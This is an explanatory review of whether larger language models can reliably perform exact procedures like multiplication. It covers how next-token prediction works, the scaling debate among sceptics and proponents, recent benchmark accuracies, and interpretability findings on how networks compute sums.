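# Can larger language models carry out exact procedures reliably?

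## What would it mean for a language model to reason exactly?

A large language model is a computer system that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Such models are the core of chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, on an enormous quantity of human writing until it predicts the next word well. A likely continuation is usually good enough for a letter or a summary, but in multiplication, computer algorithms and formal proofs, a single wrong digit or symbol spoils the result. Researchers disagree about whether making these models larger leads to dependable step-by-step reasoning of this exact kind, or only to answers that look right more often.

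### How predictions become text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a university textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" has a high probability and "of" a low one. Strictly, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits, and each model has a fixed list of them. A common English word is usually one token, while a number such as 9,716 may take several, depending on the model.

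*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The network receives "Mary" and produces a probability for each possible next word. The training program looks up the word that came next, "had", and nudges the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers) so that "had" becomes more probable after "Mary". Then it does the same with "Mary had", and so on through the rest of the text.

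Training makes these adjustments to reduce the loss, which for each token equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training on a web page that contains a wrong sum makes that wrong sum more probable. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this sort of training has no means of enforcing correctness. Like arithmetic, the formula gives no credit for a near miss. If the next token should be 716, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 616 or on 12.

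Training and use also differ in a way that matters for long calculations. During training, the network always receives the true text up to the current point, even where its own prediction was wrong. In use, it has to build on what it has written.

To answer a question, software splits it into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers and sends these lists through the layers of the trained network. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this process to finishing a film script, one predicted word at a time,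 after someone has torn off the AI assistant's reply. Because the number of layers is fixed, each forward pass can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, which formally limits what a single pass can compute.

The picking itself involves a choice. Software can take the most probable token every time, a method known as greedy decoding, but the resulting text tends to be dull and repetitive. Most systems therefore draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score *u* by τ before applying the softmax, so that the probability of token *i* is

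exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "so long and thanks for":

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

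As τ approaches zero, the top token takes nearly all the probability, and the method becomes greedy decoding. As τ grows, the four words become almost equally likely.

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable token more often, which improves accuracy only if that token is correct. Suppose that the right digit at some point in a calculation is 7, and that at τ = 1 the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4. At τ = 0.1, the model chooses 7 98% of the time. But if the two probabilities are swapped, the same change cuts the chance of the right digit from 40% to less than 2%. Users also cannot always lower the temperature. An error message posted in an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, shows that one GPT-5 model accepted only the default value of 1.

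### What written steps add

An immediate answer is one that a model gives without writing any reasoning first. A model can also write out its working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple way to get a model to do this. The prompt includes a few solved problems with the reasoning spelled out, and the model then works through a new problem in the same manner. The paper's term for the intermediate steps, "chain of thought", is still used.

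Writing out the steps helps because every token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next forward pass, so the text can serve as scratch paper for partial results. More tokens also mean more forward passes, and so more computation on the problem. The steps also let the model work in a more convenient order. A model that must give the product of two numbers immediately has to write the leading digit first, although people working with pencil and paper find that digit last.

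Newer models write such chains without any examples in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. As IEEE Spectrum described the method in 2025, the training rewards the chains that lead to the best final answers. Developers need some way to verify those answers, so they rely on mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain with a faulty step but a correct answer earns the same reward as a sound one.

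Reasoning models have also given the word "scaling" a second meaning. It used to mean increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training together. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin cite a scaling law in which the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of the available computing power. With a hundred times the computing power, a developer would train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text. In the newer sense, scaling means using more computing power while an unchanged model answers, for example on a longer chain of thought. A small model can reason at length and a very large one can answer immediately, so a claim that scaling will or will not fix arithmetic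 is unclear unless the kind of scaling is specified.

### Exact procedures

Logicians had a precise idea of mechanical work before there were electronic computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church-Turing thesis calls a method "effective", or mechanical, if it meets four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It produces the desired result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil. Finally, it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. When Alan Turing analysed such methods in 1936, he had people in mind. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed thousands of people as "computers" to calculate by rote.

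A deterministic procedure is a fixed list of rules in which each state settles the next. Long multiplication is a familiar one. To multiply 347 by 28, start with the 8:

- 8 × 7 = 56, so write 6 and carry 5.
- 8 × 4 = 32, plus the carried 5 makes 37, so write 7 and carry 3.
- 8 × 3 = 24, plus the carried 3 makes 27. The first partial product is 2,776.

The same steps with the 2, which stands for 20, give 6,940. We then add the two partial products, 2,776 and 6,940, column by column from the right. In the ones column, 6 + 0 = 6. In the tens column, 7 + 4 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 7 + 9 + 1 = 17, so we write 7 and carry 1. In the thousands column, 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The answer is 9,716.

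Now suppose that the person forgets the first carry in that addition. The hundreds column becomes 7 + 9 = 16 instead of 17, and the answer is 9,616. It has the right length, three of its four digits are correct, and it is within about 1% of the true value. It would be an excellent estimate, but it is the wrong product, and the error passes into any further calculation that uses it.

For this reason, researchers usually grade such tasks by exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right in every digit or symbol. An answer of 9,616 to 347 × 28 scores zero, just as 12 would. The measure is harsh, and it doesn't distinguish a model that has almost learned the method from one that has learned none of it. But it suits the purpose of the procedure, since people multiply step by step when they need an exact answer.

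Formal proof only partly fits this description. Checking a finished proof line by line is a deterministic procedure, but Turing and Alonzo Church each showed in 1936 that no effective method can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether a proof of it exists. A blind search would eventually find any proof that exists, but there is no general rule for when to give up. Proof therefore requires some ingenuity as well as exactness, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

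### Repeatable, right and general

People discussing whether language models are "deterministic" or "reliable" often conflate three properties: giving the same output each time, giving the right output, and reaching it by a rule that holds for every input.

Greedy decoding is deterministic only in the sense that it is repeatable. The same model should produce the same string from the same prompt, although Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services can vary even at temperature zero. A repeatable answer can still be wrong. For example, a program with a bug that always loses the first carry will return 9,616 for 347 × 28 every time, instead of 9,716.

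Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately measure repeatability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study agents, which are language models that can act by calling other programs, and they run each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency of the outcome on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds on half of its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds on nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. The measure records only success or failure, so an agent that gives a different wrong number on every run still counts as perfectly consistent. The separation matters in practice because engineers of flight software and reactor controls treat variation as dangerous even when average performance is acceptable.

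A model's answers can also be correct without being repeatable. If asked several times for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model might answer 11, then 17, then 13, all of which are correct. Correct answers can't vary when a question has only one, but a model can still produce the right answer, such as 9,716, by chance in one run and miss it in the next.

Generality is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A model whose training text included "347 × 28 = 9,716" could return that answer correctly a thousand times and then fail on 348 × 28, which is 9,744, just as a table of stored answers would. Conversely, a tired clerk may know long multiplication and apply it to new numbers, but drop a carry in a different place on each attempt. The clerk has a rule that covers every input, yet gives wrong and inconsistent answers. The definition of an effective method includes the proviso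 about making no error because the method guarantees a correct answer only when it is followed correctly.

A language model would reason exactly if it got the right result every time, using a rule that also works on inputs unlike those in its training text. A working pocket calculator is exact in a similar way, for numbers that fit on its display.

### One question or three

Whether a model can reason exactly depends heavily on what it may use. A person can multiply 347 by 28 in their head, on paper, or with a calculator. Similarly, a language model can answer immediately, answer after a chain of thought, or work within a larger system in which other programs calculate or check. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* makes similar distinctions. It separates what a model can do in one forward pass from what it can do in ordinary chat, and treats whether tools could make up for any weakness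 as another question. It also notes that people are not fully general reasoners without tools either. Few could play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their heads, even though the rules are simple.

When a model answers immediately, its answer depends on what the network computes inside its layers. The relevant evidence includes tests that don't let the model write out intermediate steps, studies of its internal calculations, and mathematical results about what such a network could compute.

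When a model writes out its steps, each one may be easy, such as 8 × 4 plus a carried 5, but a long procedure requires thousands of them in the right order, with every slip corrected. The useful experiments here vary the length of the task and record where the first error appears.

In the third case, the model hands the exact part to a tool. It may call a calculator, write and run a short program, or submit a proof to a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies every step. The model then no longer has to multiply correctly, but it still has to pose the right problem. If it sends 347 × 82 to the calculator by mistake, it gets back 28,454, which is the correct product but not the answer to the original problem. So a high score for such a system does not show that the model can multiply by itself, and a model that scores low when answering immediately may still succeed with a tool.

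## What did people expect from larger models, and why?

Most early predictions about larger language models were about answers given immediately, since reasoning models did not exist yet. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. The two had much the same design, so comparing them gave researchers a rare chance to see what scaling up the training would do by itself. Some saw GPT-3's arithmetic as the beginning of real calculation, while others saw in it a weakness that critics of neural networks had described decades earlier.

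### An argument from 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain others. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book could easily understand only one of them, because each entry can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that English speakers understand both because people build the two sentences, and the thoughts behind them, from the same parts.

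A symbolic system works on the form of an expression. Given "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", it can apply a rule that takes any statement of the form "A and B" and returns B. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works on new sentences. The neural networks of the 1980s had no such rules. They learned by adjusting the strengths of connections, and a network would infer B from "A and B" only if the statistics of its training examples led it to do so. It might behave systematically after training, but its design didn't guarantee this.

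Fodor and Pylyshyn also compared knowing a language to knowing addition, which covers an unlimited number of sums even though no one can do them all. They attributed people's mistakes to limited memory and attention, because people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Rumelhart and McClelland, two leading network researchers, had objected that human abilities really are limited, and that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such a sentence overloads memory and does not show that the rule is missing. Tests of language models on long sums have the same problem, because a wrong answer could come from a similar limit or from a missing rule.

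A network that added perfectly would not refute the 1988 argument, because it might have learned to implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits do. But the argument does suggest that if a network learns only from frequencies, it should do best on common cases and fail unexpectedly on some rare ones.

### What GPT-3 could calculate

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. A typical question was "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. In the "few-shot" condition, the prompt started with some solved problems, which showed answers but no working. In the "zero-shot" condition, it contained no solved problems. These are the percentages of correct answers, as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints them:

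| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |

Size made a large difference. Brown and colleagues' next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything else.

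Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was attempting the arithmetic. They searched its training text for the three-digit problems in their test, in two common formats, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake people make when calculating but not when looking up answers in a table. This is decent evidence against plain memorisation but weaker evidence for a general rule, because a model could combine fragments of familiar sums without having a method that covers all of them.

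GPT-3's accuracy on sums also falls faster with length than occasional errors would explain. If it got each digit right independently and with the same probability, its score of 80.4% on three digits would imply about 93% per digit. It would then score about 75% on four digits and 70% on five, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%.

Sceptics could point to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), which reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlated strongly with how often the numbers occurred in collections of text. It also reports that GPT-3 could handle small numbers, and large ones that may be common in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321, but did poorly on large numbers in general. This is roughly the pattern that Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of learning would suggest.

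But part of the trouble may have been how GPT-3 received the numbers. Its tokens divided large numbers unpredictably, so the hundreds digit might begin a token in one number and end a token in the next. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) further trained the much smaller GPT-2 on numbers broken into single digits. GPT-2 then did well on the four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had failed. The paper concluded that such models could learn addition and subtraction, but that multiplication required a higher level of reasoning.

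### The sceptics

In January 2020, before GPT-3 came out, the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. He treated GPT-2 as a test of the view, often associated with John Locke, that intelligence needs little more than experience to learn from. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and had no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects or numbers. It wrote fluently, but when Marcus gave it a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. Marcus called its knowledge "superficial and unreliable" and thought it was time to invest in other approaches. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid system that would reason with explicit knowledge and models of the world.

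GPT-3 did not change Marcus's view. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) described new failures and again complained that users could never really trust the output.

The claim most relevant to exact procedures came later, in *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023), which discussed MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew, whereas a pocket calculator would have scored 100% throughout. Marcus concluded that the model was generalising by similarity to its training examples and that language models on their own never learn the algorithm. The results clearly show that MathGLM was unreliable, but the reason is less clear, since a tired person who knows the rule would also do worse on longer problems. Separating the two explanations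 would require comparing the model's accuracy on problems of equal length that are close to the training examples and far from them, or examining the network's internal calculations.

The blogger nostalgebraist was more impressed by the models than Marcus was, but still expected little from further scaling. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) argued that the big advance had already happened in the smallest models of the new type, and that making them larger mostly "de-noises" abilities they already have. The post predicted that larger models would be more robust and easier to use, but not smart in any new way. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it".

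Much of the argument was about measurement. Models also learn to reproduce the mistakes in their training text, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A larger model may also score better because it is better at identifying the task the prompt's author intended. Adding solved examples to the prompt, for instance, raised GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from 34% to 80% without changing its parameters. But even with the examples, it scored only 9% on five-digit addition, so an unclear prompt can't have been the whole problem.

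To find out what a model can do, nostalgebraist preferred to train it directly on the task. After such training, BERT-Large did roughly as well as GPT-3 on most of the language tasks in the GPT-3 paper, despite being about 500 times smaller. GPT-2's success with separated digits is also consistent with this view, although the extra training may have taught GPT-2 to add instead of revealing that it already could. Nostalgebraist finally posted the draft in November 2021, noting that they no longer endorsed every claim in it. The forecast that little would come of better reasoning now looks wrong. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, though such models also receive a kind of training that the forecast did not consider.

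### The case for scale

Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the most specific account of why larger models might learn to calculate exactly. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to a great deal of varied experience, with enough computing power. Gwern described a large network as containing a vast number of smaller models that compete to predict the data. Those that memorise learn fastest, so they predict best at first. But they have to grow as the number of examples increases, while a model that has the rule for addition does not. With enough data, the simplest model of arithmetic that predicts the text well "just is arithmetic". Gwern thought the shift from memorising to calculating might be sudden.

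This idea is attractive because a short rule would cover every sum, while a table of sums grows quickly. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, which might fit inside GPT-3. For numbers below a million, the table has a trillion entries, several times as many as GPT-3 has parameters.

The weak point is that ordinary text may not push a model hard enough to learn that rule. Few web pages contain sums of random six-digit numbers, so a model that gets them wrong is penalized very little in training. Nostalgebraist made a more general version of this objection. Both he and Gwern expected larger models to keep getting better at prediction, and nostalgebraist accepted that a model which captured every pattern in human writing would have most human abilities. But he argued that the abilities people care about might depend on the last small improvement in prediction,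 which could be out of practical reach. Gwern also acknowledged that no one could tell from the smooth prediction curves which abilities would appear when. He blamed GPT-3's weak arithmetic scores on bad prompts and the way the system split up numbers.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, based his expectations on the track record of earlier models. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) describes a cycle in which Marcus lists things a model cannot do, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander tried Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, which now correctly counted three trophies and four cookies. By his scoring, it correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed.

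In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem had changed. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Davis also spotted a flaw in Alexander's retest, which used only prompts that the old model got wrong, so the scores could rise but never fall. When Davis ran the full set of questions, the improvement was smaller and some answers had become worse.

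### How the bet came out

Alexander's actual bet was about image generation, and he made it with a commenter called Vitor. In 2022, image generators often put the right objects in the wrong relation, for example drawing lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of five such scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander says he claimed victory after three months but withdrew the claim when outside graders judged only one of the five scenes correct. In January 2024 they judged two correct. In June 2025, ChatGPT 4o produced all five, each on the first try, and Gwern, the judge they had both chosen, agreed that Alexander had won.

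The bet is fair evidence that particular failures go away, but poor evidence about whether models can be exact. The rules required only one good picture in ten, so a model that drew each scene correctly just 20% of the time would have had about a 99% chance of winning. ChatGPT 4o did much better than that, but it still failed on a harder prompt from Alexander, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline. The terms also didn't require the improvement to come from size.

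In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the claim that AI had mastered the composition of images. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or similar ones. Within minutes he found new failures, including a prompt for a three-headed bear that produced a bear with two heads. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

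### Can a fixed failure count as evidence?

In April 2025, Kaj Sotala made the strongest version of Marcus's point about public prompts in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Sotala listed simple tasks that current models failed and said that future success on them would be "zero evidence" that the models were approaching general intelligence.

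One task was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. Several models made illegal diagonal moves. In Claude 3.7's solution, pieces vanished and reappeared, even though it wrote in its chain of thought that it had checked the answer several times. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, but it is 15. (The shortest distances the pieces must travel add up to 15, so no solution can be shorter.) Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. Sotala took this to mean that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it unless prompted. Developers could easily train them on this puzzle, but that wouldn't help with the next unfamiliar task.

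There is a sensible reason for this position to count failures in its favour but not successes against it, even though that makes it sound impossible to refute. A result is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose that a model that can generalise has a 95% chance of passing a published test, and that a model that can't, but whose developers have seen the test, has a 90% chance. It is then defensible to call a pass "almost no evidence", though "zero" is a slight exaggeration. If the chances on a new, unpublished test are 80% and 20%, the model that can generalise is four times as likely to pass.

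Sotala also said that if scaling went back to improving generalisation at its earlier rate, he would take more seriously the possibility that it could lead to general intelligence. Sotala was initially about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall assessment, but lowered this to 30% at most within days, after a discussion with commenters. Other commenters reported that OpenAI's newest reasoning models could now solve the puzzle, in at least one case by writing a search program.

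Arithmetic suits the kind of test this argument requires. There are about 8 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a researcher can always pick new problems, and checking the answers doesn't require subjective judgment.

### Predictions that later evidence can test

Applied to exact procedures, these positions lead to four predictions:

- If Gwern is right that enough training produces real arithmetic, a large model's accuracy should not depend on how common the numbers are, and it should hold up on numbers longer than those in training. Marcus, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, would expect gaps wherever examples are rare.
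- If nostalgebraist is right, small models should be able to do most of what large ones can after direct training on the task. A procedure that only large models can learn, however carefully someone trains the small ones, would count against this.
- Alexander expects a bigger model to fix any particular list of failures within a year or two.
- Marcus expects new failures to remain easy to find, at least until the end of 2027, in models that work without symbolic tools.

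Alexander and Marcus could both be right if each new model fixes the old failures but has others. We have to measure how often models fail on new problems to learn whether they are becoming dependable.

### Where researchers stand in 2026

By July 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* surveyed the dispute, nobody denied that reasoning models could produce accurate and important results. Researchers now disagree mainly about how the models produce them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks they reason as a person would, and he attributes some well-known negative findings to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks they do something closer to "approximate retrieval", in which the chain of thought helps the model find and combine pieces of reasoning from its training. In his view, the models mostly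 do not learn the algorithm behind a procedure, and developers keep using more examples and better rewards to extend what the models can do.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that written reasoning improves accuracy, but she worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons, especially in fields where answers are hard to check. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

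## How do models do arithmetic when they must answer at once?

The dispute about how reasoning models reach their results is easier to examine in the simpler case where a model has to answer a problem such as 347 × 28 immediately, so any calculation has to happen inside the network. Some researchers have measured how often such answers are right. Others have traced the internal steps behind them, mostly for sums of two small numbers.

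### How accurate are immediate answers?

Large models can now multiply three-digit numbers immediately with few mistakes. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report that most models solve more than 90% of such problems without written reasoning, while five-digit multiplication is beyond even the leading ones. They therefore compared thirteen models on 1,000 problems with two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only the number. The same models also did calculations that chain together five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99, including divisions and remainders. These are the percentages of correct answers:

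| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Chained operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 31.5 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 | 11.9 |
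| GPT-5.2* | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 | 12.4 |

For the models marked with an asterisk, Baherwani and colleagues couldn't force the reply to begin with the answer. They instead discarded replies that showed working, so the remaining problems may be easier than the full set.

GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right in 2020, so most of these scores are a large improvement. The cause is harder to identify, because developers usually change a model's size, training text and training methods together. Skill at one kind of arithmetic also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Qwen3.5-397B has the best multiplication score but solves less than a fifth of the chained problems. The numbers in the chains are small, but the model needs each result before it can do the next operation, and it has only a fixed number of layers.

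The scores also depend on how people run the model. Qwen3.5-397B got no four-digit multiplications right when the prompt had no solved examples. With ten examples, it got 90.6% right on a local installation and 99.3% through an online service. The software also sampled tokens at a temperature of 1, so some errors in the table may not be the model's most probable answers.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for a simple measure that predicts where accuracy collapses. Their measure, arithmetic load, is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that aren't zero. For example, 347 × 258 has six digits and no zeros, so its load is 36. The load of 347 × 200 is only 6 × 4 = 24. They fitted a curve to each model's results, and for factors without zeros the curves give these accuracies:

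| Digits in the factors | Load | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 36 | 91% | 99% |
| 3 and 4 | 49 | 64% | 96% |
| 4 and 4 | 64 | 18% | 68% |
| 5 and 5 | 100 | under 1% | under 1% |

The newer model handles slightly longer numbers, but its accuracy then falls just as steeply. This agrees with the claim that five-digit multiplication is out of reach, though the experiment did not strictly test immediate answers, and some models may have written out steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced at least ten times as many tokens as the others, made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only near 360, which corresponds to factors of about ten digits each.

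### Which digits go wrong

Small models make enough mistakes for us to see patterns in their errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer. The problems included every pair of one- or two-digit factors and a random sample of larger pairs, up to three digits by four.

Overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest of the five. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of the two-digit pairs right, 2.6% of the three-digit pairs and 0.8% of the largest problems. Accuracy also fell as the number of carries increased, so a problem like 40 × 22, which needs no carrying, was easier than one like 99 × 55, where three columns produce a carry.

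The wrong answers were usually close. Those from Qwen3.5-2B missed by 1.1% on average, which would be about 107 for 347 × 28 = 9,716. Qwen3.5-2B also wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens place, and 92.7% of them matched the right digit in being odd or even. If the model had picked wrong digits at random, about 44% would have matched, since four of the nine possible wrong digits do. So for 9,716, an error like 9,736 was much more likely than one like 9,726.

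Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. They didn't look inside the network to check, but arithmetic makes the idea plausible. The parity of a product's tens digit depends only on the last digit of each factor and the parity of that factor's tens digit. For example, 347 and 28 both have even tens digits, so we can treat them as 7 and 8. The product of 7 and 8 is 56, which has an odd tens digit, as does 9,716, the product of 347 and 28. There are only 400 such combinations to learn, whereas the exact tens digit depends on the last two digits of both factors, which gives 10,000.

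The pattern was different in the highest places. In the ten-thousands place, 64% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, as they would be after a mistaken carry, and in the hundred-thousands place 85% were. These figures come from fewer cases, because only the largest problems have digits in those places.

It isn't clear how general the odd-even pattern is. It was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama and Gemma. Tokenization alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gemma reads each digit separately, as Qwen does. Llama reads up to three digits as one token, but separating the digits with spaces didn't produce the pattern. Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate for it to appear.

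### Many narrow rules

To find out why a model makes particular mistakes, researchers in a field called interpretability examine its internal calculations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it in every layer. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and its feed-forward part then changes each list separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

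Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models that anyone can download, mainly Llama 3 8B. To test which components the model used for 226 − 68, for example, they first ran it on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded each component's activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with the recording, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, changed. A large change meant the component was important.

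A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Several rules together can identify an answer that no single rule could. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it ends up with the highest score.

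Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they switched off every neuron that implemented a particular rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. It didn't fall to zero even on the targeted problems, partly because each answer depends on several rules and the remaining ones still made the right number more likely.

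This also suggests why a model can fail on one problem and solve a similar one. On average, more of Llama 3 8B's rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The difference was small and each group had only 50 problems, so this only hints at an explanation.

The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They also found that the rules built up gradually across versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. They saw no sign of the sudden switch to calculating that Gwern had thought possible, but they could have missed it, because the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well.

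One weakness of this account is that people chose the types of rule. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to one of these types, but they acknowledge that the model may divide the work in some other way. All four models also read several digits as one token. The school method works on one digit at a time, so a model that reads digits separately might calculate differently.

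### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by asking how a model stores numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, among other models.

In all three models, the internal state for a number *a* was close to a combination of *a* itself and the pairs

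cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

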